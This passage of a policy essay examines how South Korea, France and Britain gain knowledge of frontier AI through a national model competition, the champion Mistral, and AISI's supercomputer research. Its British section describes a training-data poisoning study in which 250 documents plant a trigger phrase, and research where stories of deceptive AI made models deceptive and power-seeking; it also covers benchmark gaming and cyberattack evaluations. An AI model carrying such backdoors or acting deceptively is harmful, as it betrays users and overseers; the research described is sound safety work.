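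The ministry kept the same split between benchmarks, experts and users but changed the tests. It replaced the two sets of international benchmarks with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a San Francisco company's combined score from nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and acting as an agent. The index was worth 25 points and the NIA test 15.

The ministry also added a panel of ordinary citizens. About 1,400 people applied, the ministry drew 200 at random, and 185 gave scores, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The citizens' scores counted for 10 points, and those of the 49 professional users for 15.

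At first the ministry announced only which teams had advanced. After Motif objected and the other teams agreed to disclosure, the ministry published every team's scores, which appear in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
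| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif lost because of the user tests. On benchmarks and expert marks alone, it would have come second, 0.1 points behind Upstage. The ministry said the citizens' panel had not affected the outcome, and the figures confirm this, since Motif would still have been last without the panel.

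The way the ministry converted the index scores also affected the result. It divided them by four to fit its 25-point scale, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four points. If it had instead given the best model all 25 points and scored the others in proportion, Motif would have finished third with about 79 points, and LG, the winner in January, would have been eliminated with about 78. Neither method is obviously wrong, and because the result depends on which one is used, it is weak evidence of which company builds better models.

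The ministry defended its weighting, telling Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, that the project values practical use as well as performance and that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand. The experts praised Upstage for putting its model into the web portal Daum and running it on Korean chips, and SK Telecom for large-scale commercial use. These are sensible things for an industrial policy to reward, but they are facts about a company's business, and a large telecoms group will usually have more customers than a start-up.

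이승현 (2026), an outside defender of the ministry, points out in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* that the index tests only English text and that Motif came last on the NIA test. He argues that if the index alone had decided the outcome, every team would have spent public money on trying to rise in a foreign company's rankings. But he agrees with critics that written judgements by ten experts are a weak basis for 35 points and that nobody else can reproduce them. He wants the state to measure usability by how often a model completes set tasks.

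A simpler flaw in the user tests was that the testers knew which company had made each model. Motif suspected that they favoured well-known companies. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, notes that nobody has established how much this affected the scores. The ministry had doubted that hiding the names would help, since a tester can often find out a model's identity by questioning it. By November it was talking with the teams about a double-blind test for the third round.

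#### Could a team have trained for the test?

In July an American data company, AfterQuery, approached the teams with training data and methods that it said could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. 이승현 adds that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied doing any special training to raise its score, and nobody has shown that it broke a rule. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning a test's particular questions instead of the skill behind them).

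People in the industry told 서, however, that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which alone cannot establish what data a team used. Outside tests of American models have the same limit. For its own teams, the ministry can make access to training data and logs a condition of support. An official who has dealt with the Motif affair has good reason to ask what a foreign developer trained on before accepting its benchmark results, even if the developer is unlikely to answer.

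### The gap and the change of policy

The ministry published a comparison with foreign models when it announced the August results. In index scores released on 13 August, Claude Opus had 63 points, Fable 5 had 62, GPT 5.6 had 61 and Motif had 47. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the 95% target. 95% of the top score is almost 60, so that threshold was generous. Motif reached 75% of the top score, and the three teams that stayed in the competition reached between 49% and 59%.

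The index is a weighted average of test results, so a model with half the points is not half as capable in any practical sense. The target of "95% of performance" therefore had no clear meaning until the ministry tied it to a particular test. In January, when each team had its own foreign model to match, two of the five earned full marks for that comparison. On a common index seven months later, even the best Korean entrant was far short of the target. This was because the ministry had chosen a stricter measure and the foreign models had improved, not because the Korean models had become worse.

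Officials concluded that they were spreading their chips too thinly. Each remaining team would get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the third round, up from 768. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won (some $30 million) per team for six months. But the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said at the August briefing that there was growing agreement on moving away from the competitive format. A few days later the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier could still be valid when AI changed every three to six months.

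In September the ministry dismissed Motif's objection and announced a separate project to build a frontier model. It would invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in return for shares, and companies would have to match the money. According to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), most of the money, 3.9 trillion won, will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the other 800 billion won will pay for data.

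Bae told parliament in October that the ministry had first considered giving this work to the competition's two winners. It then decided that giving one or two companies ten times as many chips would look like favouritism, and opened the project to other applicants, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

The aim is lower than the word "frontier" suggests. In an interview with 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies, but thought that combined public and private money could produce something close to the best Chinese open models. This goal is more precise and more modest than the 95% target of 2025, which suggests that the ministry had become better at judging what its companies could achieve.

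Some academics doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model if it succeeded. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted that the first project had also set out to build a frontier model. Choi wanted the government to be clearer about its goals, since next year's frontier will differ from today's.

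Parliament approved the money on 2 December 2026 as part of a 9.4 trillion won AI budget for 2027. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that 4.6 trillion won of this is for a world-class independent model, covering GPUs, data and support for skilled people. Meanwhile, the old competition continues. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry expects to name the final two in mid-February.

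### Did the ministry need to fund models to learn this?

The evidence about American models was free to the South Korean government, because Artificial Analysis publishes its index and any official could have looked up Claude's 63 points. The government needed Korean models only for the other half of the comparison, and some of those would probably have existed without the competition, since LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, made a similar point when the ministry explained its change of course. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing in 2025, and that South Korea had lacked a strategy.

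Ryu said in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* (이나연, 2026) that the rethink began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and a member of parliament cited a draft budget for the frontier project dated 29 May. An American company's announcement had therefore changed Korean policy well before the ministry measured the gap through its own competition in August.

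The competition did give officials experienced people to consult about that announcement. Ryu says the ministry asked the teams whether giving each of them more GPUs would close the gap, and they answered that the country would have to pool its resources. Engineers who had just trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters could judge this better than civil servants, which is roughly how absorptive capacity should work. But the companies also stood to gain from a much larger programme, so their advice needed checking.

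Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost only about $15 million at current prices. They rank it as the best open model from outside China, ahead of those from Nvidia and the well-funded American start-up Thinking Machines. Two Korean models more than twice its size scored lower. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major country can afford a strong model of its own.

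After seeing the same result, the ministry asked for 4.7 trillion won. Both can be right, because building a good open model is a different goal from matching Claude, and Motif was still 16 points behind. But a ministry that knows how much Motif 3 cost can ask hard questions of a company that wants a hundred times as much money.

This knowledge of domestic companies is the clearest return on the money. Without the competition, officials would have had little evidence that a tiny start-up could outscore LG and SK Telecom on an international index, or of how much a team could achieve with 768 GPUs. Officials might still waste this knowledge. Motif receives no more support from the project, and Kan and colleagues fear it may have to leave the country to find money and chips. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University urges the government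 to treat the losers' skills as a national resource too.

The ministry also gained practice in testing. It could have got some of that practice more cheaply by running released American and Chinese models through the NIA test, but companies in a competition have money at stake and look for weaknesses in the method. Motif's complaint led to the publication of the full scores and drew attention to the conversion formula and the unblinded tests. Anthropic would have little reason to dispute a Korean agency's private test of Claude, so mistakes in it could go unnoticed for longer.

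Much of this experience belongs to people outside the ministry. Five of the eight judges who picked Motif as the extra team had taken part in earlier selections, as 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* reports from a parliamentary hearing. Members of parliament objected that this was unfair. The overlap is useful for learning, though, because a judge who has read several teams' plans and logs can spot what is unusual in the next set. The government could keep that advantage and address the objection by employing a few such people permanently and having others choose the winners.

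The competition did not help the ministry assess unreleased systems. Its comparison could include only models that Artificial Analysis could test, so it left out the internal Anthropic model from August 2026 that Kaplan disclosed in December.

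## What the French government learns from Mistral

Emmanuel Macron made Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, the standard-bearer of French innovation, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026). France therefore did not need a competition to find its national AI company. A domestic champion is a home-based company that a government favours with money, contracts or political support, and it can inform that government in several ways. A public investor may sit on its board, ministries that buy its models talk to its engineers, and regulators receive its filings. Its executives also advise officials and testify in parliament, and people move between the company and the state.

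Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, founded the company in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. On 12 May 2026 he gave sworn evidence to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), puts Mistral's staff at 1,000 and its research budget for the year at €1 billion. In September the company raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, which valued it at €21.3 billion, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026).

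### How the state can look inside the company

*Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) recounts that the French government supported Mistral's fundraising in 2023. Mensch told the deputies that Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has a board seat, which he presented as a sign of good governance. But he was answering a question about Campus IA, a huge data-centre project near Paris in which Mistral holds a very small share, so he may have meant that project's board. He did not say how large any Bpifrance stake in Mistral is or what rights come with it.

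A seat on Mistral's board would be useful because directors normally see budgets and plans and can ask why a model is late. But directors owe the company confidentiality, and an investment bank's representative is more likely to know about finance than about training runs. The state is also only one of many investors. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, points to others from the United States, Asia and the Gulf, and a deputy has complained in a question to the government that the main investors are not European (Assemblée nationale).

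The armed forces have the closest working relationship with Mistral. In March 2025 their AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with the company, and the Ministère des Armées described it as a step towards a strategic partnership. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement lets the forces and their affiliated bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* lists the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service among those bodies.

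Mensch described Mistral's role in this work as a duty to advise. The company explains how its tools work and how reliable they are, and the armed forces then decide how to use them. AMIAD and Mistral also do joint research on robotics, automation, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data (Mistral (2026)). This research should teach AMIAD's engineers more than buying finished software would. The listed themes do not include assessing foreign models, though the same engineers would be sensible people to ask about it.

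Civilian ministries mostly learn as customers. In November 2025 the finance ministry and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, agreed to trial the Mistral Medium model across several ministries (Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025)). The government has also announced a single "sovereign" assistant for all public employees by the end of 2026. Even so, Mensch estimated that French public bodies provided only about 10% of Mistral's software revenue. He said the company had nothing in French central government on the scale of its work in Luxembourg.

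Officials who use such an assistant every day learn which parts of their work AI can do, but they may underestimate how good AI has become. On the current version of the index that South Korea used, Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 5 points and the company's best model scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. A civil servant who had used only a Medium model could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the American companies were exaggerating AI's progress.

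France and Germany also made an arrangement with Mistral and the German software company SAP in November 2025. A Berlin summit on digital sovereignty that month brought more than €12 billion in announced investments and partnerships, according to SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026). SAP sells the software that large organisations use for accounts and personnel, so through this arrangement the two governments are more likely to learn about adopting AI than about what American laboratories are building.

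Mistral's filings under the EU's AI Act go mainly to the European Commission, so French ministries learn little from them. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, mentioned that export controls on dual-use technology apply to the company's defence work with France's allies. These controls give French authorities some knowledge of what Mistral sells abroad.

Mistral has also worked with Ademe, the state's environment agency, to measure the environmental impact of its models over their whole life cycle, and was about to do the same for its newer models. The gain in knowledge is modest, but someone at Ademe has now seen how a model developer accounts for its energy and water use, and can draw on that to question an American company's figures.

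People have also moved from the state to Mistral. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, became an adviser to Mistral when it was founded. Such moves mainly help the company understand the government. To understand AI better, the government would need Mistral's engineers to spend time at AMIAD or the national cybersecurity agency, ideally soon after finishing a large training run.

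### How close Mistral is to the leaders

The value of Mistral's technical advice depends partly on how good its own models are, which has changed a great deal. Mistral Large 2 ranked 11th of 93 models when it came out in November 2024. Its score of 129 on Epoch AI's capabilities index matched that of an OpenAI model released two days later. Mistral Large 2 now ranks 171st of 260, and the best score has risen to 167, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*.

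Mistral recovered much of the lost ground with Large 4, which it previewed on 6 October 2026 and released as an open-weight model later that month. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months, and Mistral says it used 3,800 GPUs. Together, these figures imply about 5.5 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than Apertus took, but on newer chips.

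Large 4's score of 26 comes from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests appear to be much harder than those behind the Korean results in August. Motif 3's score of 47 in August therefore does not mean that it is stronger than Large 4. The score of 26 is the average of four categories, which Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The categories differ in difficulty, so these figures cannot show which skills are Mistral's weakest relative to its rivals.

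Two blind comparisons of coding show more clearly how far Mistral is behind the leaders. In the first, professional annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. The preview of Large 4 averaged 3.74, ahead of three Chinese open-weight models but behind Claude Opus 5, which averaged 4.22. In the second, graders compared the final version's answers with other models' answers in pairs. According to Mistral, they preferred Large 4 to the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 64% of prompts, but to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

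Mistral published both results and had no reason to favour Claude. Opus was not Anthropic's strongest model by the end of the year, so Mistral was further behind the frontier than these figures show.

Large 4 roughly ties with GLM-5.3 on an independent index of coding agents. If it is about level with the best Chinese open models more generally, it is, like them, four to ten months behind the leading released systems. FrenchWeb similarly judged in October that Large 4 was not yet level with the best American systems but had advanced enough to keep Mistral competitive.

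Mistral should be able to train larger models soon. It borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power. That is two and a half times as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI has. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral owned the largest computing cluster in France.

He also told them that the company was aiming for one gigawatt by 2029, and that this would still not be enough. He estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years. The record sum Mistral raised in September would cover less than a tenth of that.

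### What the company knows that a ministry does not

Mensch and his co-founders worked for large American companies before they started Mistral, and he said the experience had convinced them that a few firms would come to dominate the field. Unlike most civil servants, they know first-hand how such a company's laboratory chooses its projects and allocates its chips. But they left by early 2023, before reinforcement learning brought the large gains that Kaplan describes. Later recruits can bring more recent knowledge, though not their former employers' trade secrets. An engineer can often tell a minister whether a claim sounds plausible without revealing anything confidential, and the minister may find even this useful.

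Mistral's own experience with reinforcement learning is more recent. The company continued this training on Large 4 for three weeks between the preview and the final release. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on tasks done by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%, and the model generated 30% less text.

An official who knows about this result should expect an American company's internal model to differ noticeably from its public one after only a few weeks, even without new pretraining. This helps in judging claims about unreleased systems, although it does not show how good any particular one is.

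Mistral also understands the business it shares with the American firms. It buys chips, negotiates for electricity and sees which customers choose a competitor. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral's qualified annotators now often have doctorates. He added that the company increasingly relies on software environments that check a model's work automatically, for instance by running its code. A ministry could use such details to judge whether an American developer's spending plans make sense.

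Mistral can also help officials interpret test results. In one cybersecurity test, a model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero. According to Mistral's announcement, the American models refused to do the task, so their scores are little evidence of whether they could. Without that explanation, an inexperienced reader might conclude that France had overtaken the United States in hacking.

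State authorities were also among the selected outsiders who tested Large 4 for about three weeks before Mistral released the weights. They used a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is similar to the access that Kwon and Casper say regulators lack for American companies' internal models. Mistral does not name the states involved. If French agencies took part, they gained practice in testing an unreleased system with fewer safeguards, which they could use if Anthropic or OpenAI ever gave them the same access.

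However, Mistral may know no more than the government about a specific American system. At the May hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe asked Mensch whether he had been able to try Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed security officials. Latombe added that Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, had told the inquiry he had not used it himself. Mensch replied at length about Mythos but did not say whether he had tried it.

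### What Mensch says about the pace of AI

In that reply, Mensch accused an American competitor of being very good at "the marketing of fear". He said that models' ability to find and exploit security flaws had been rising for six months in a "linear and predictable" way, and at every company at once. He added that Mistral's own models could find all the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

This differs in tone and content from what American executives say. Altman has set March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher, and company chiefs have suggested that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030. Mensch gave the deputies no date for either. He described AI as a commodity like electricity, and his main forecast was that European organisations would spend the equivalent of 10% of their payroll on it within three or four years.

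He does, however, expect AI to have large effects. He expected some jobs almost to disappear and warned of competition for electricity and a much larger trade deficit, a combination he called explosive. His evidence about Mistral itself resembles what Amodei says about Anthropic. He said Mistral's engineers no longer write code but instruct AI agents to write it. Productivity had doubled in six months, he said, and it had become possible only in that time to leave an agent working on a task for a whole day.

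The claim about steady progress has held up less well. The time horizons METR measures grow exponentially, doubling every few months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, which is hard to reconcile with every company improving at the same time. The pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show that its progress sped up sharply around February, three months before Mensch testified.

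The figures do not directly refute Mensch, because pretraining loss is not the same as hacking skill and METR saw no similar acceleration in a general index of capabilities. But the figures concern the part of the frontier a government most wants to know about, and nobody at Mistral could see them in May. Mensch was describing the trend in models that outsiders could observe.

Mensch's claim about the security flaws would have been fairly easy to check. A government agency could give a Mistral model the old, unpatched software and count how many flaws it finds. The test would have to exclude hints, because a flaw in millions of lines of code is much easier to find once someone has published its location. The deputies did not ask Mensch for such a test.

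### An adviser with something to sell

Mistral gains if governments and companies believe what Mensch told the inquiry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mensch warned the deputies against letting Mythos scan the French army's code, saying the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to undo (The Decoder, *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*). This may well be good advice, but following it would also keep a competitor out of a market that Mistral already serves.

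To win customers, Mistral has to argue that its models are nearly as good as the American ones, but to win political help, it has to argue that Europe is in danger of falling hopelessly behind. Mensch made both arguments in one afternoon, telling the deputies that Mistral could match Mythos at finding flaws and that Europe would become a "vassal state" unless it acted. Both could be true, since a company can have good models and too few chips, but an official should notice which argument a given statement supports.

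Some of his figures were also inconsistent. He first put 10% of Europe's payroll at about €1 trillion a year. Later he equated the same 10% with 400 gigawatts of computing, which would bring in about €8 trillion a year. He also gave a cost of €10,000 a year for each of 400 million people, which comes to €4 trillion, not the €8 trillion he stated. None of the five deputies present pointed out these errors. He probably made them because he was speaking without notes, but they concern the size of the market he was asking the state to help Mistral win.

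Mistral's written claims can be generous as well. The summary at the top of its October release says Large 4 leads open-weight models in defensive security. A chart further down shows Large 4 scoring 51% on a cybersecurity index, compared with 57% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, also an open-weight model.

#### The AI Act and later lobbying

France's position on the AI Act shows why such interests matter. In the late 2023 negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued that regulation that stood alone or got in the way of innovation could badly damage a country's prospects in AI. The French government was then giving political and financial support to Mistral, which was a few months old. Chavez describes similar German support for Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company.

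This does not prove that either company persuaded its government, since both states had their own reasons for wanting an AI industry and would probably have worried about strict rules anyway. But the dispute was partly about how dangerous general-purpose models were and what their developers should have to do. A government that relied on its national champion to answer those questions would have been getting its answers from a company that the rules were about to bind.

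Mistral has remained critical of regulation, though it does not oppose every rule. Mensch complained to the deputies about overlapping laws on data, copyright and AI. He said Mistral can afford its compliance team of five, but the laws might deter a new entrepreneur. He argued that regulation favours large American companies because they can afford to comply and have more lobbyists in Brussels. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, the company's head of public affairs, then argued for a European preference in public purchasing and a strict definition of a sovereign cloud, both of which would help Mistral compete with American suppliers.

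The government has its own interest in believing Mistral. Ministers who have presented the company as proof of French success will not want to hear that it is far behind, and the officials who chose it for a contract may also prefer good news. South Korea's ministry could eliminate a weak team and continue with the others, but France has staked much more of its prestige on one company, which makes a frank assessment of it harder to publish.

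#### Why a biased second source can still help

A biased adviser can be useful if the listener knows what the bias is. Suppose an official thinks an American company's claim about its new model is equally likely to be true or false, and asks Mistral, which would prefer it to be false. Say Mistral would accept the claim 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If Mistral accepts it, the official should become 80% confident that it is true (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1)). If Mistral disputes it, the official's confidence should fall only to 40% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9)).

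The numbers are invented to illustrate how to weigh the evidence. Mensch's dismissal of Mythos is weak evidence against Anthropic, because he would probably have said much the same if Mythos were extraordinary. Mistral gave stronger evidence that Anthropic is ahead when it published tests in which graders preferred Claude, and so did Mensch when he admitted that distillation cuts costs but does not let a follower catch up.

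The method works only when the two companies have different interests. Mensch and Amodei agree that AI now writes most of their companies' code, but both companies sell coding tools, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On that subject, a ministry would do better to ask Mistral's engineers for records of how long comparable projects took before and after they began using agents.

Besides giving opinions, Mistral could try to reproduce an American result while officials watch. It has the staff and chips to do so, and AMIAD could request it through its contract and research partnership with the company. The government would then be relying on an experiment it had seen, which is much closer to first-hand knowledge than an executive's testimony.

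Mensch's views reach politicians. A Senate committee had already heard him in May 2024 (Sénat's *Mistral AI audition de M. Arthur Mensch*), and a deputy later cited him in a question to the government about Mythos. But neither Mensch nor Herblin-Stoop gave the inquiry an example of Mistral's advice changing a ministry's judgement of an American system, and a deputy's question is not evidence that a minister changed their mind.

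According to the same parliamentary question, Anthropic was negotiating with the European Commission to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos (Assemblée nationale). The Commission wanted its own experts to examine the American model, even though Mensch had said that European models could find the same flaws.

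## What national supercomputers let governments test for themselves

Britain considered a national model early, but its Foundation Model Taskforce decided not to fund a "BritGPT". *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former Taskforce member, does not give the reasons for this decision or the expected cost.

Instead, the government built up its ability to examine other people's models. It opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance. The government also spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* (2025). The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that the machine ranked 11th in the world in November 2025.

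The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI a share of public computing for evaluating models, attacking their safeguards and analysing frontier risks, and lets it decide how to divide that share. The stated reason is that AISI must be able to work independently and at scale. Japan's and India's schemes have no such link between public chips and the officials who assess foreign AI.

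### What a government can do with downloaded weights

A closed model stays on its developer's machines. A government sends it text and gets text back. The developer chooses which version the government uses, can change or withdraw it at any time, and may keep a record of what the government sends.

Once a government has copied an open-weight model to its own machines, it can run the same version for years, keep its questions secret and record every value the model computes. It can also retrain the model, for instance to remove its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team.

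The freedom to retrain a model matters for testing safeguards. In October 2026 AISI reported that developers can make open-weight protein models safer by leaving dangerous data out of pretraining. This protection would not necessarily survive further training. Testing whether it does means training the model further, which the developer of a closed model would have to allow.

Some experiments need more than a model's weights. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) worked with four levels of access in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They examined an attack in which someone plants documents in a model's training text so that a trigger phrase later makes the model misbehave. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker must control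 a fixed percentage of the text, which would make very large models hard to attack.

For the main experiment, the team pretrained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 10 to 40 tokens of text per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

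The team then resumed pretraining Pythia, an older model whose makers had published their code and many intermediate versions, from the halfway point. This let the team study the order and density of the poisoned text without doing a full run. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The team found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack.

The researchers had only the finished weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, so they could poison its post-training data but not its pretraining data. They could reach OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only through the company's public fine-tuning service, on OpenAI's terms. Across these experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

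Training the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, assuming the usual six per parameter per token. That is one twenty-seventh of the compute used to train Apertus, and the whole of Isambard-AI could do it in a day and a half at 35% utilisation. The finding is relevant to American systems that no British official has seen inside, because their developers also train on text from the open web. Applying it to those systems is still an extrapolation, because the largest run used only about one five-thousandth of 10²⁶ operations. The result may not hold at that larger scale, although it barely changed as the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold.

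The result also matters to governments that plan to rely on foreign open-weight models. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that Chinese models could contain hidden triggers, and that finding them remains an unsolved problem. Having the weights does not solve it, because ordinary tests reveal a trigger only if someone happens to try the right phrase.

### What AISI has run on Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the machine's first year. Most of the ten projects it describes are on subjects unrelated to frontier AI, such as heart disease, air pollution and sick cows. Two are AISI projects, one of which is the poisoning study.

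The other came from Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group. It wanted to know whether training a model on many stories about deceptive AI makes the model more deceptive. Nobody can test this on a finished model, because its training data already includes such stories, so Geodesic pretrained its own models and controlled all the text. It wrote fake news stories, research articles and fiction in which AI behaved well or badly. The bad examples led to deception and power-seeking, while the good ones had the opposite effect, which was strong even when they made up just 0.1% of the data.

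According to the university, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's synthetic datasets in its own experiments. This is some evidence that research on small models can be informative about large ones, since a leading company thought the idea worth testing. It also means that OpenAI now knows whether the effect holds in its own models, which are probably much larger, while the British government will find out only if OpenAI publishes the results.

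A later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), credits AISI's grant of time on Isambard-AI with making the work possible. It also thanks OpenAI and Anthropic for free use of their models, which the researchers used to write training text and mark answers. Even with access to public chips, the researchers still relied partly on American developers, though an open-weight model could probably have done these jobs, but less well.

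The poisoning study comes closer than Apertus to giving a government first-hand knowledge. Four of its thirteen authors, including the lead author, Alexandra Souly, work at AISI, so some of the people who ran the experiment are colleagues of those who advise ministers. Three more work at Anthropic, so the study benefited from the company's staff, although it didn't need the company's permission.

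Much of AISI's other testing hardly needs a supercomputer. AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A ministry without a national cluster could afford such tests. Isambard-AI is useful mainly when researchers want to train models or examine their internal workings, or when they cannot send their questions to an outside company.

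### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, a week after the release and before the weights were due, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests.

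One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model must try to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage up to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker take over the program. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

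The text of the assessment does not give an average ExploitBench score for the best American models, but Shen (2026) reports 76.2% in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
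| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was thus the strongest open-weight model on these tests but still well behind the leaders. The two bodies also combined scores from several benchmarks into one measure of hacking ability, but Kimi K3's figure came from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the others. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The model's one success in ten attempts shows that it can break into a small, badly protected company when someone gives it a foothold, but is much weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended one.

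TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. Any government with enough hardware can now repeat the ExploitBench part without asking Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company recommends running the model on at least 64 closely connected chips, just over 1% of the number in Isambard-AI. The Last Ones is harder to repeat because experts must first build the simulated network.

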